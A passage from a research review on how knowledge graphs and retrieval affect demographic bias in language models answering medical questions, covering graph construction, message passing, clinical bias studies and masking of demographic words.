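The exact rankings of occupations by bias are less reliable than the general finding. *Diversity matters* (Das, Guda and colleagues, 2023) applied the same measure to Wikidata samples from 13 countries and regions. The list of most biased occupations changed a lot depending on the sample and the type of embedding.

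### How bias enters a graph, and what differs in medicine

*The Lifecycle of "Facts"* (Kraft and Usbeck, 2022) reviewed 18 papers on bias in knowledge graphs and found that bias can enter at several stages of construction. Volunteers decide which facts to add to Wikidata, where women make up only 28.71% of the people with a stated gender (Kronk, 2026, *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*). *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025) found that White people make up 37% of the people in Wikidata but 84% of the scientists.

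Designers also decide which kinds of nodes and relations a graph may contain. Software that extracts facts from text makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. One program that Kraft and Usbeck discuss made more errors with female names than with male ones. They add that accurate facts can mislead too. A graph in which every US president is male is correct, but a model could learn from it that women don't become president.

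Much of this doesn't apply to a graph of diseases and drugs. PrimeKG contains no people and no gender relation, so Fisher's team would have nothing to adjust. The fact that metformin treats type 2 diabetes doesn't link the drug or the disease to a sex or an ethnic group.

But people and software build medical graphs too. *BELHD* (2024), which introduces an entity-linking program, gives the hypothetical example of a gender-biased linker that matches "postmenopausal osteoporosis" to the general node for osteoporosis. If developers used its output to fill a medical database, the mistake could spread to every model trained on that database. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a medical graph built from PubMed abstracts and acknowledges that the graph inherits demographic patterns from them. The researchers did not test whether those patterns affect any group of patients.

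### Facts that are missing

A graph can include only what researchers have studied, and they have not studied all groups equally. The clearest figures come from Janusmed Sex and Gender, a Swedish drug database that is not itself a knowledge graph. *Sex and gender differences in drug treatment* (Karlsson Lind, Rydberg and Schenck-Gustafsson, 2023) reports that 20% of the database's 400 drug substances had clinically relevant sex differences. For another 22%, data on sex differences were missing or hard to interpret. These were mainly older drugs, which attract little new research, so the gap will probably persist. The 22% somewhat overstates the problem because it includes some drugs for conditions that only one sex can have.

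A graph may also leave out differences that researchers already know about. Some drugs, including the antibiotic erythromycin, can trigger a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes, and the risk is higher for women. A plain edge from erythromycin to this side effect is the same for every patient. *Considerations and challenges for sex-aware drug repurposing* cites an analysis of US adverse-event reports that found 20,817 sex-specific drug risks. Some of these may reflect women reporting side effects more often, but a graph that can't represent sex can't include even the well-established ones.

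Evidence on ethnicity is more limited. *Perspective on Bias in Biomedical AI* (2026) finds that omics studies, which measure large numbers of genes, proteins or other molecules at once, rarely report participants' demographics. People who build graphs from this research often can't tell which populations a finding applies to.

No one seems to have published an audit of how well UMLS or PrimeKG covers different demographic groups. A simple audit would count how many of the relevant sex differences that Janusmed lists, for roughly 80 substances, appear in the graph. PrimeKG would probably contain few of them, since it doesn't represent patients' sex.

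Facts missing from the graph do the most harm on questions where the patient's sex or ethnicity is relevant, but the counterfactual test deliberately excludes those questions. In the questions it includes, the same facts are missing whether or not the question mentions the patient's sex or ethnicity. A graph could therefore leave the answer-change rate unchanged and still help women less than men.

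Gaps could plausibly also raise the answer-change rate indirectly, though this is untested. If a disease that mainly affects one group has few edges, the graph contributes little to the scores, and the answer depends more on the text, including any irrelevant demographic words.

### Graphs that include groups of patients

Unlike QA-GNN's graph, the graph behind Kahun, a commercial diagnostic tool, can attach a population to a fact. Kahun's developers mapped more than 20 million medical relations from over 50,000 publications. Avnat, Levy and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, used the graph to write exam questions for *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (2025). Each question combines a source (usually a disorder), a target (usually a symptom or sign) and a background (usually a relevant population). The questions cover 7,746 disorders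 and 474 background items, which include demographics, habits and family history.

Most of the questions ask how often people with a disorder have a particular symptom or sign, and a single figure for everyone can be wrong for each group. Suppose a symptom occurs in 60% of men and 40% of women with a disease, and in 20% of people without it. If a patient had a 20% chance of having the disease before anyone knew about the symptom, Bayes' rule gives these new probabilities:

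| Figure in the graph | Man with the symptom | Woman with the symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 60% for men, 40% for women | 43% | 33% |
| 50% for everyone | 38% | 38% |

The graph with separate figures is more accurate for both patients, but it also makes the model's estimate depend on sex, including in vignettes where the right answer is the same for men and women. If two options are nearly tied, a five-point shift may change the answer.

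The risk is greater with race, because some of the medical literature reflects outdated practice. For years, laboratories used equations that gave Black patients a higher estimate of kidney function than other patients with the same blood test result. In 2021 a task force of US kidney specialists recommended an equation without race. A graph built from older papers could contain the race adjustment, and a model might apply it whenever a vignette included the word "Black".

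Even current research uses racial and ethnic categories inconsistently. *Use of race, ethnicity, and ancestry data in health research* describes studies that never define them, which encourages readers to assume that differences between groups are biological. *Racial biases in healthcare*, a study of the reference tools that clinicians consult during appointments, found that professionals understood "race" as anything from genetics to location. The tools can't easily resolve this because the papers they draw on also disagree. Neither work examined a knowledge graph, but an edge that only links "Black" to a disease would have the same problem, because it would neither define the category nor explain the link.

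### A sex node in DR.KNOWS

Even a general medical vocabulary can supply demographic nodes. *Leveraging Medical Knowledge Graphs Into Large Language Models for Diagnosis Prediction* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents DR.KNOWS, a system that finds paths through a UMLS graph and adds them to a language model's prompt. In one of the paper's examples, the system matches words in a patient's notes to the nodes "female", "fever" and "sepsis", and starts its search from each of them. Changing the patient's sex would therefore change where the search begins, even if sex were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

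This doesn't show that QA-GNN's graph has a node for "female", because the two systems use different parts of UMLS. The node may also have little effect in DR.KNOWS, because the system's weighting method normally gives rare concepts more weight, and "female" must appear in a large share of patient notes. That method could give more weight to a less common demographic term, such as the name of an ethnic group.

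Gao and colleagues acknowledge that UMLS may reflect the medical fields and patient populations from which it was built. They say DR.KNOWS reduces this problem by choosing paths that fit the individual case, but they report no test of bias. They also suggest that future versions could use demographic details to judge which paths are relevant. That might help when sex or ethnicity matters to the diagnosis, but it would add another way for irrelevant attributes to change the facts the model receives.

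### A medical graph with social factors

The most direct medical evidence comes from a graph that includes patients' social circumstances. In *Integrating Social Determinants of Health into Knowledge Graphs*, Shang, He and colleagues (2024) combined hospital records with observable signs of disease from PrimeKG to build a graph with 7,909 nodes and about 1.1 million edges. Some nodes describe education, economic situation, living environment, social support, and the use of alcohol, tobacco and drugs.

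The team trained a graph neural network to predict links between drugs and diseases, and then checked whether the predictions depended on social factors. For two opposite social nodes, w₀ and w₁, the measure of bias is

D = |score for drugs linked to w₀ − score for drugs linked to w₁|.

A fair model, by this definition, has a D of zero. The team found bias for several social factors.

D compares different drugs, so a large D can reflect sound medicine as well as unfairness. For example, a drug for alcohol withdrawal will mostly have links to patients who drink, and it should score differently from other drugs for many diseases. The study did not cover sex, ethnicity, sexual orientation or names, and its model did not answer questions about individual patients. It suggests that social information in a graph can influence medical predictions, but not that this information would change answers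 to vignettes.

Such graphs may become more common. The University of Virginia's *Bio-Health KG* already combines biomedical and social data in a network of more than 110 million facts.

### Associations in the names of nodes

Bias could enter even if every edge were fair, because QA-GNN and DR.KNOWS both take their node embeddings from the encoder SapBERT. If SapBERT gave "HIV infection" and "homosexual" similar embeddings, adding "homosexual" to a vignette could strengthen the messages between the question and the disease, although no edge connects the two terms. Neither paper reports a check for this.

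*Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models* provides lists of medical conditions for testing whether a model's embeddings associate each condition with words for men or women. Some associations are correct, such as those for prostate cancer and ovarian cancer, so one list contains only conditions that are about equally common in both sexes, including meningitis and cellulitis. A strong association with one sex on that list would suggest bias. Anyone could run this test on SapBERT without training a new system.

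### Message passing between similar people

Research on social networks has found that graph neural networks can amplify bias. Each round of message passing makes linked nodes more alike. If people link mostly within their own group, the members of each group become more alike, and the model can more easily use the difference between groups.

In an invented example, six people each have one number, and a model answers "yes" for anyone whose number is above 5. One round of message passing replaces each person's number with the average of their own and their neighbours' numbers.

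| Stage | Group A | Group B | "Yes" in A | "Yes" in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before message passing | 9, 6, 3 | 7, 4, 1 | 67% | 33% | 33 points |
| After, with links only within groups | 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |
| After, with everyone linked | 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 0% | 0% | 0 points |

With links only within groups, the group averages are still 6 and 4, but the groups no longer overlap, so the prediction depends entirely on group membership. When everyone is linked to everyone else, the gap disappears, but so does all the information about individuals.

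Dai and Wang (2020), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, measured demographic bias on Pokec, a Slovak social network, where they predicted people's field of work and treated their region as the sensitive attribute. In one sample, about 95% of the links joined people from the same region. A model without the graph made the positive prediction at rates that differed by 3.8 percentage points between regions. Using a graph neural network raised accuracy from 65.3% to 70.2% but widened that gap to 9.9 points.

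Other work supports this explanation. Lin, Kang and colleagues (2023) trained models on Pokec without using anyone's region as an input. The graph neural network's embeddings still revealed the region of many people whose neighbours mostly shared it. Their paper, *BeMap*, also shows mathematically that unbalanced neighbourhoods can amplify bias. *FMP* (2022) found that bias in artificial networks generally grew more when a larger share of links joined members of the same group.

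### Why this may not transfer to medical graphs

In all these experiments, the nodes are people or stand for people, and messages pass between members of the same group. This amplifies bias in social networks, but it does not happen in QA-GNN. The diseases and drugs in its graph have no sex or ethnicity, and each question has its own subgraphs, so no information passes from one patient to another.

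Averaging might weaken the effect of a demographic word. Suppose adding "Black" changes the context node by one unit. A disease node that takes a plain average of itself, the context node and three other neighbours would change by 0.2 units in the first round. But QA-GNN learns how much weight to give each message and how to transform it, so it could also magnify the change.

An effect like the one in social networks could still occur if diseases that mainly affect one group had many links to each other. An association between "Black" and sickle cell disease, for example, could then spread to related conditions. The graph of Shang and colleagues is closer to the social-network case, because drugs linked to the same social node all receive messages from it and may become more alike. A system that links patients directly to similar patients would be the closest match, since many of a patient's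 neighbours might share the same sex or ethnicity.

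## What happens when current language models are given outside knowledge?

Outside knowledge can make a language model's answers less biased or more biased, depending on what the added material favours and how closely the model follows it. On medical exam questions, outside knowledge raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy without creating a detectable gap between patient groups. Most of the other evidence comes from tests about stereotypes, politics and famous people, and almost all of it involves added text rather than knowledge graphs.

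The usual way to give a language model outside knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. A search program finds passages related to the question, and the model receives them in its prompt. Retrieval can remove sensitivity to demographics only if the model already has it, so the possible benefit depends on how the model behaves without retrieval.

### Emergency patients with different labels

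Ungrounded models show the largest effects when they recommend care. In *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 500 emergency department cases, and two physicians checked 200 of them. Each case had a control version with no demographic label and 23 versions with labels such as Black, bisexual, homeless or high-income. Nine other models answered four questions about every version (how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient, and whether the patient needed a mental health assessment), giving 432,000 answers in total.

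The journal version followed in April 2025. It had 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million outputs, according to UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, and 32 versions of each case, according to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026), in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. Its main findings match those of the 2024 preprint, which gives these differences from the control patients:

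| Question | Model | Patient label | Difference in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Homeless | +0.840 |
| Mental health assessment | GPT-4o | Transgender man | +0.584 |
| Mental health assessment | Qwen-2-72B | Bisexual | +0.528 |
| Admission | Phi-3.5-mini | Homeless | +0.230 |
| Tests | Qwen-2-72B | High-income | +0.220 |
| Urgency | Gemma-2-9B | Homeless | +0.056 |
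| Urgency | Llama-3.1-70B | Black | +0.050 |

The urgency question has two answers, one point apart, so a difference of 0.05 means the model rated about five more patients in every 100 as urgent. The mental health question also has two answers, so the differences there are very large. Their exact size is uncertain because the preprint also reports the two GPT-4o differences as increases of 73.3% and 40.6%, which imply different scores for the same control patients.

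The urgency results may be due to chance. Only two of the nine models showed significant differences. Testing 23 labels on nine models takes 207 comparisons per question, and about ten would pass the 0.05 threshold even if the labels had no effect. Chance can't explain the mental health assessment results, where all nine models showed significant differences, often with p-values below 0.001.

Omar and colleagues did not measure how much the models' answers change when a case is reworded neutrally. But sensitivity to any added words would not explain why high-income patients got more advanced tests than the control patients, while low-income patients got fewer. Some of the labels may also be medically relevant. For example, a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. However, UCSF CODEX notes that the differences in the models' answers did not match what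 doctors would recommend.

### The direction can reverse

*Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness* (Tessler, Omar and colleagues, 2026) later found some of these effects in the opposite direction. The study gave 12 models 100 emergency cases of dizziness, each in a neutral version and with 33 different labels. The models answered five yes-or-no questions about each version ten times, producing 2.04 million answers. Repeating the questions averages out much of the random variation between runs.

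The differences were again largest in mental health, but this time the models referred homeless patients 7.7 percentage points less often than neutral ones, and Black transgender women 12.2 points less often. The models also recommended brain imaging 4.0 points more often for low-income patients, whereas in the earlier study high-income patients got the extra tests.

The two studies used different cases, questions and sets of models, so they don't contradict each other. They suggest that a model's bias for or against a group isn't fixed across clinical tasks. Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences were largest in ambiguous cases and shrank when the vignette gave clearer diagnostic information.

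### Sensitivity on exam-style questions

Results from tests based on exam questions are more mixed. The six models tested by Purkayastha and colleagues changed about a fifth of their answers, though the test had no noise floor. Of the 68 changes by MedGemma 27B whose direction could be classified, 47 were towards more aggressive care.

They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether the models' explanations contained stereotypes. It flagged 3,128 of them, or 58% of the comparisons, and put more than 60% of those flags in a category called "Other". No clinician checked its judgements, so the count is weak evidence of how common stereotypes were.

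Ghosh and colleagues looked for smaller effects in GPT-4.1's reasoning. They took 2,000 medical questions in which physicians had marked the decisive findings, and made extra versions by deleting one finding at a time. They wrote each of the roughly 23,000 resulting texts in three forms with different pronouns. They then measured how similar GPT-4.1's explanations were across the three forms, on a scale where 1 means the same content.

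The average similarity was between 0.84 and 0.86, depending on which pronouns the researchers compared. For each comparison, they read 200 pairs of explanations from near the bottom 5% for similarity. In some pairs, GPT-4.1 treated a different finding as decisive or left out a step in the patient's care, while in others only the tone differed.

These results don't show that the pronouns caused the differences. The main analysis doesn't compare two runs of the same prompt, and GPT-4.1 might score 0.85 on that comparison. Also, one program swapped "he" and "she" in the questions and another introduced "they", so some differences may come from the rewriting.

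The study by Yang and colleagues, which did include a noise floor, suggests that the effect of gender on exam answers is small. If grounding removed the whole effect from their larger model and left the floor unchanged, the answer-change rate would fall by only 1.4 points. Grounding could help more with open recommendations, where the effects can be much larger.

### Why recommendations show more than exam answers

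An exam question usually contains enough information to make one option clearly best. A question such as whether a patient with chest pain needs a mental health assessment often includes no decisive fact, so the model starts with a weaker preference for one answer over the other.

Suppose the model's margin for "yes" over "no" is m, and its probability of answering "yes" is

P(yes) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−m).

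A demographic label that raises the margin by 0.5 has very different effects on a close case and a clear one:

| Case | Margin before | Margin after | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0 | 0.5 | 50% → 62% |
| Clear | 3 | 3.5 | 95% → 97% |

The label has the same influence on the model in both rows, but it changes 12 of every 100 answers in the ambiguous case and only 2 in the clear one. This fits both the dizziness study and McCalla and colleagues' finding that racial differences in eating-disorder diagnoses appeared in ambiguous cases.

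Whether a test reveals bias also depends on the answers it offers. A question about antibiotics would not reveal that a model associates bisexual patients with mental illness. *MedQA* options are mostly diagnoses, drugs and mechanisms that fit the vignette at least loosely, whereas Omar and colleagues asked about mental health after every case, even when the complaint was purely physical. The *MedQA* questions have also been public for years, so models may have memorized some of the answers.

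*Racial bias in AI-mediated psychiatric diagnosis and treatment* (2025) found a similar contrast when it tested four models. Their diagnoses showed little bias, but they often proposed inferior treatments when the case stated or implied the patient's race, so a test of diagnoses alone would have missed most of the problem.

### Retrieval and medical exams

The closest test of retrieval in medicine is *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* (2025), presented at the NeurIPS conference. It uses DiversityMedQA, a set of *MedQA* questions in which the patient's demographics were edited without changing the right answer. The researchers selected 300 pairs of questions that differed in the patient's gender and 300 that differed in ethnicity.

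GPT-4o mini answered the questions alone and with passages retrieved from medical textbooks or from StatPearls, a collection of reference articles for clinicians. The team tried two search methods: BM25, which matches words, and MedCPT, which compares meanings.

Without retrieval, the model answered 69% to 71% of the original questions correctly, and its accuracy did not change significantly after the edits. Retrieval raised accuracy to the low or middle 70s, again with no significant difference between groups. For this model and these sources, outside knowledge improved accuracy without obviously reducing fairness.

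The test could easily have missed a moderate cost, however. For two groups of 300 answers with accuracy near 70%, the smallest gap that the researchers' test would detect 80% of the time is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 300) = 0.105,

or 10.5 percentage points. A paired test would have been more sensitive.

The study also compared only group accuracy, not individual answers, so it provides some evidence that retrieval does not favour one group but doesn't show whether retrieval makes the answer for a patient depend less on an irrelevant detail.

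### Stereotypes, and the cost of explaining

Research outside medicine covers more types of bias. *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems* (Parihar and Cheng, 2026) tests for more than 13, including race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. In its main test, Llama-3-8B completed sentences by choosing between two words, one of which fitted a stereotype. In one sentence, Julius rescues either "men" or "women" in distress.

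The bias score for a sentence is

max{0, log P(s) − log P(a)},

where P(s) is the probability of the stereotyped word and P(a) is the probability of the other word. With natural logarithms, a stereotyped word that is ten times as probable as the alternative gives a score of 2.3. The researchers compared scores with and without retrieval, and with and without an instruction to reason step by step before answering.

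| Type of answer | No retrieval | Passages from Wikipedia | Passages from the web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.72 | 2.33 | 2.31 |
| After an explanation | 2.77 | 3.41 | 3.53 |

For direct answers, retrieval lowered the score in nine of ten categories but raised it from 2.07 to about 2.5 for socio-economic status. It also lowered scores on two tests with open-ended answers.

Parihar and Cheng conclude that outside context helps and reasoning hurts, but the harm seems to come from combining reasoning with retrieval. Reasoning raised the overall score by only 0.05 without retrieval, and by 1.08 or 1.22 with it. The prompt asked the model to cite documents in support of its decision, and a retrieved passage is unlikely to mention whom Julius rescued. The model may therefore have constructed a justification from a stereotype and loosely related text.

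The explanations did seem to affect the answers. When the researchers cut an explanation short and made the model answer, its answer matched the one it gave after the full explanation only 60% of the time.

It is less clear why retrieval lowered the score for direct answers. Parihar and Cheng credit the variety of the outside text, but any extra text might have had the same effect, and they did not test irrelevant passages. Retrieval might also have made the model's predictions less confident overall. If it shrank every gap between log probabilities by 15%, the score would fall from 2.72 to 2.31 even though the model still gave the same word the higher probability in every sentence.

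The results also depend on the model. With Mistral-7B, retrieval raised the word-choice scores for disability, nationality and socio-economic status. Each experiment was run only once.

### A conflicting result on the same model

An earlier study found that retrieval made Llama-3-8B more biased. In *The Other Side of the Coin*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether they agreed with 1,000 stereotyped statements. The table gives the share of statements each model agreed with. The range covers two search methods and two sources, Wikipedia and web pages.

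| Model | No retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3% | 16.7–57.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.9% | 15.2–25.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.9% | 3.3–4.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 33.5% | 32.0–39.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 29.8% | 21.0–23.1% |
| GLM-4-Flash | 13.2% | 1.9–5.7% |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0.5% | 0–0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that retrieval tends to harm small models and help large ones. The two larger Llama 3 models are the best evidence, because they belong to the same family and agreed with the same share of statements before retrieval. With retrieval, the smaller of the two became much worse and the larger became slightly better. The researchers suggest that small models are less able to detect biased material in a passage.

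They also say that the choice of search method has little effect, which is true for most of the models but not for the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B. With Wikipedia as the source, that model agreed with 16.7% of the statements when BM25 chose the passages and 43.1% when Contriever, a search method based on meaning, did.

The two studies probably got different results for Llama-3-8B because their tasks differ. In Parihar and Cheng's test, the model has to choose one of two words. In the agreement test, it can reject the statement, and without retrieval it nearly always did. A passage that repeats or seems to support a stereotype can make the model less likely to reject the statement, but it might have little effect on a choice between two words.

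For medicine, the safest conclusion is that retrieval can increase or reduce bias in the same model, depending on the task. Neither test involves a patient, and a model that rejects every stereotyped statement could still recommend different care for two patients with the same symptoms.

### When the sources lean one way

Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, explain why retrieval can have opposite effects. They tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on questions with two answers, neither more correct than the other. One set asked political questions with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. The other asked for an important person in an occupation and offered a man and a woman, such as Plato and Susanne Langer for philosophy.

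Their bias score is the share of answers that favour one side minus the share that favour the other. It runs from −1, for answers that are always left-leaning or always male, to +1, for answers that are always right-leaning or always female. With one retrieved document, their formula is

R_b = w × E_b + L_b + ε.

R_b is the bias of the model's answers with retrieval, E_b is the bias of the retrieved documents, and L_b is the model's own bias. The weight w measures how closely the model follows the documents, and ε is the remaining error. If several documents are in the prompt, each position p has its own weight:

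R_b = Σ w_p × E_b^p + L_b + ε.

Llama 3.1 8B gives one example of each effect:

| Topic | Model alone | Retrieved document | Model with the document | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | −0.72 | −0.12 | −0.30 | Less biased |
| Gender | −0.073 | −0.80 | −0.80 | More biased |

In the gender test, the model alone chose men and women almost equally often. But the collection of biographies contained many more men, and the search program's results were skewed even further towards men. Putting the numbers into the formula gives −0.80 = w × (−0.80) − 0.073, so w is about 0.91, which means the model's choices closely followed the bias in the documents.

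The same method fails for politics. Solving −0.30 = w × (−0.12) − 0.72 gives w = −3.5, but Zhao and colleagues expect a weight between 0 and 1. This happens because they define L_b as the model's bias without retrieval but estimate it by fitting a line to many runs with different mixtures of documents. The fitted value is the bias that remains when the documents are balanced, and it can be much smaller than the bias of the model alone. If w were 0.9, for example, the fitted value would be −0.30 + 0.108, or about −0.19.

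A weighted average, which is not the formula in the paper, describes both cases using the model's measured bias without retrieval:

R_b = w × E_b + (1 − w) × L_b.

For politics, a weight of 0.7 gives 0.7 × (−0.12) + 0.3 × (−0.72) = −0.30. For gender, the weight is 1. The weights for Qwen 2.5 7B, another of the four models, are almost the same, at 0.71 and 0.98. On this reading, retrieval pulls the model's answers towards the documents, so it reduces bias if the documents are more balanced than the model and amplifies it if they are less balanced.

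Four numbers per model are too few to prove that the weighted average is right, but the fitted formula has stronger support. Zhao and colleagues used it to predict the bias of document mixtures they had not used to fit the line, and they count 17 of 24 settings as successes. The predictions were best with two documents and worst for Gemma 2 9B with five documents on the gender questions, where the formula explained only about 40% of the variation.

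The documents probably influenced the models more in this experiment than they would in a medical system, because the prompt told the models to choose an answer based on the context and the questions had no right answer. In an exam question, a model would also have clinical facts from the vignette to weigh against the retrieved text.

### When a refusal looks like fairness

Some models scored as more politically biased with retrieval, but this may be because they refused fewer questions. Mistral 7B's score went from −0.225 without retrieval to −0.32 with one document. Without retrieval, it refused to answer 65.5% of the political questions, and each refusal counted as zero. Its average score on the 69 questions it did answer was therefore −0.225 ÷ 0.345, or −0.65. With one document, it answered every question and averaged −0.32, so its answers were more balanced than before.

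A model that refuses to answer will look unbiased on this kind of test. On the gender questions, Mistral refused every time without retrieval and less than 1% of the time with one document, and its score went from 0 to −0.78. This comparison isn't exact, because the questions a model refuses may differ from those it answers.

In a medical test, a measured increase in bias after adding retrieval might come from questions the model previously refused to answer. For example, a model might decline to recommend treatment when a question mentions a patient's ethnicity, but answer the same question with retrieval. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately for each group, with and without retrieval.

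### A claim about training with a graph

Kumar, Kumar and Shalini (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Bias in LLMs through Knowledge Graph-Augmented Training*, make the most direct claim that a knowledge graph reduces a language model's bias. Their method adds the graph during training. A graph neural network turns the graph into embeddings, and the system joins them to the language model's own:

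E_integrated = E_LLM ⊕ E_KG.

Here ⊕ means placing one list of numbers after the other. The team says it fine-tuned GPT-4 this way and improved the model's results on two datasets, Bias in Bios and COMPAS. Bias in Bios is a set of short biographies for testing whether a model links occupations to gender, and COMPAS is a set of criminal records for testing predictions of reoffending.

| Dataset | Claimed improvement |
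|---|---|
| Bias in Bios | Demographic parity up 15%, accuracy up 5% |
| COMPAS | Equal opportunity up 10%, racial bias down 7% |

Demographic parity means that a model makes a given prediction at the same rate for each group. Equal opportunity usually means that the model correctly identifies the same share of positive cases in each group.

Even if the figures are right, they can't show that the graph was responsible. The team also trained on examples with changed demographics and used adversarial training, which penalises a model when a second network can detect the sensitive attribute. Both methods are designed to reduce bias without a graph. The paper gives no results for a model trained with these methods but no graph, which would be needed to isolate the graph's effect.

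Other parts of the paper make the figures hard to trust. Kumar and colleagues never name the knowledge graph they used. The abstract lists Gender Shades, Bias in Bios and FairFace as the datasets, while the methods section lists Bias in Bios, CelebA and COMPAS. CelebA is a set of face photographs, and the paper gives no bias results for it. OpenAI has not released GPT-4's weights, and Kumar and colleagues don't explain how they attached new embeddings to the model. The paper also gives no sample sizes or margins of error, and leaves unclear whether "up 15%" means a relative change or percentage points.

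Kumar and colleagues say in their introduction that medical knowledge graphs have already reduced bias in diagnostic suggestions, but the source they cite is a survey of graph neural networks in healthcare. They tested no medical questions themselves. At most, they report that a combination of several methods improved some fairness scores, with no usable estimate of what the graph contributed.

### From retrieved text to retrieved facts

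None of the tests above gives a current language model facts from a medical graph and then varies the patient's demographics. The experiments with PrimeKG and SPOKE used graphs with recent models, but they measured accuracy and answer quality. The results from text retrieval are therefore the best available guide, though they apply only partly to graphs.

These findings apply best to systems that convert graph facts into sentences and add them to the prompt. The model then reads "buspirone treats anxiety" much as it would read the same statement in a textbook. It may follow the fact closely, be more likely to answer, or use the fact to justify a conclusion it reached for another reason. The findings apply less well to QA-GNN, where a separate network processes the graph and the language model never reads the facts as text.

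Sources also differ in how much demographic information they contain. A textbook passage may state that a disease is more common in Black patients, and the model could give this too much weight when the patient's symptoms suggest a different disease. PrimeKG has no nodes for ethnicity, so its facts are less likely to include such a statement. A graph that attaches populations to its facts, like Kahun's, would be more like a textbook in this respect.

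Search can introduce a further difference. A text search usually compares the whole question with each passage, so adding "Black" to a vignette may bring up different passages. A graph search that starts only from diseases and symptoms would return the same facts with or without the added word. But a graph search that compares the full question with the names of nodes, or has a language model write the database query, could still return different facts.

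The weighted average gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose an added word shifts the model's own preference by ΔL and the preference of the retrieved material by ΔE. The shift in the final answer is then

ΔR = w × ΔE + (1 − w) × ΔL.

| Retrieved material | w | ΔE | ΔL | ΔR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Same facts for both patients | 0.7 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
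| Different passages for each patient | 0.7 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Facts that don't help choose an option | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The numbers are invented, apart from the weight of 0.7, which comes from the political questions. In the second row, the word has less than a third of its original effect because the model relies mostly on facts that are the same for both patients. In the third row, the model is more sensitive to the word with retrieval than without it. The last row may describe many exam questions, where PrimeKG barely changed strong models' accuracy.

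The formula also assumes that the model gives the facts the same weight for every patient. The added word could change those weights, as it can with QA-GNN's relevance scores, and identical facts would then affect the two answers differently. To detect this, researchers would have to give a model the same graph facts for the neutral and edited vignettes, then compare its answer-change rate with the rate when the system searches again for each version.

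## Which changes could make a grounded system less sensitive, and what do they cost?

Removing demographic words from a question before the system processes it would stop those words from affecting the answer, but it would hide details that some patients' treatment depends on. Other changes keep those details, but they leave some sensitivity, make the system answer fewer questions or require more computing. Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these changes reduces demographic bias in a medical system with a knowledge graph, so most of the evidence comes from language models that use no graph.

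### Masking the whole question

Shaier and colleagues suggest masking, in which a program searches the question for demographic words and removes them. Let m(x) be the masked form of a vignette x. If masking turns the neutral vignette and the edited one into the same text,

m(x_i ⊕ c) = m(x_i),

then the encoder, the entity linker and the graph neural network all receive the same input for both patients. The answer-change rate is zero, provided that the system always gives the same answer to the same text.

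To make the masked text match the neutral version, the program has to rewrite the vignette and not just delete words. One version of the situational anxiety vignette describes "a 23-year-old bisexual female" and later calls her "she". The masked text should say "a 23-year-old patient" and "they", exactly as the neutral version does. Replacing "female" with a placeholder would not work, because the neutral version has no placeholder and the model could react to it.

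Masking this patient's sex and sexual orientation is right because neither affects the answer. Across all 100 vignettes, removing the patient's sex left QA-GNN's accuracy at 40% and raised BioLinkBERT's from 39% to 40%.

Suppose a pregnant 24-year-old woman has severe acne that antibiotics have not cleared, and one of the answer options is isotretinoin, which works well but can cause serious birth defects. A program that removes every word revealing the patient's sex must remove both "woman" and "pregnant". Isotretinoin may well be the best option for the patient described in the masked question. Even if the graph lists pregnancy as a contraindication, nothing in the masked text matches the node for pregnancy. The system would therefore give this woman the same answer as a patient who isn't pregnant, even though isotretinoin would be dangerous for her pregnancy.

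If the program keeps the word "pregnant", it protects the patient but also reveals her sex. Developers could mask a word only when it is irrelevant to the question, but a person or a program would have to judge relevance for every new question.

It is hard to say how often masking would do harm. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, 2026) created 1,144 pairs of prompts from HealthBench, a set of health questions. The prompts in each pair differed only in whether the person was black or white, or female or male. An AI model, following rules developed with experts, judged that 87 pairs (8%) needed different answers and that another 176 (15%) could reasonably have either the same answer or different ones. Exam questions may depend on demographics more often. *FairMedQA* (2025) reviewed 1,273 exam questions and kept 801 for testing bias. The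 472 it rejected include questions where sex or race might matter, but also questions with no patient and questions that need an image.

A word list will also miss indirect clues, such as a missed period or a way of speaking. A language model could remove these by rewriting the whole case or by extracting the clinical facts into a structured form. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) uses rewriting for stigmatising descriptions of patients, with instructions to keep every objective clinical fact. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) compares the two methods. In both, the model still reads the demographic details, so it might keep different findings for different patients.

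A model may also assume a sex when the text gives none. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) tests for this by asking four models to assign a sex to patients in neutral vignettes, first with and then without pressure to choose. If a model assumes that every masked patient is a man, women will get the answer suited to a man, but the answer-change rate will still be zero.

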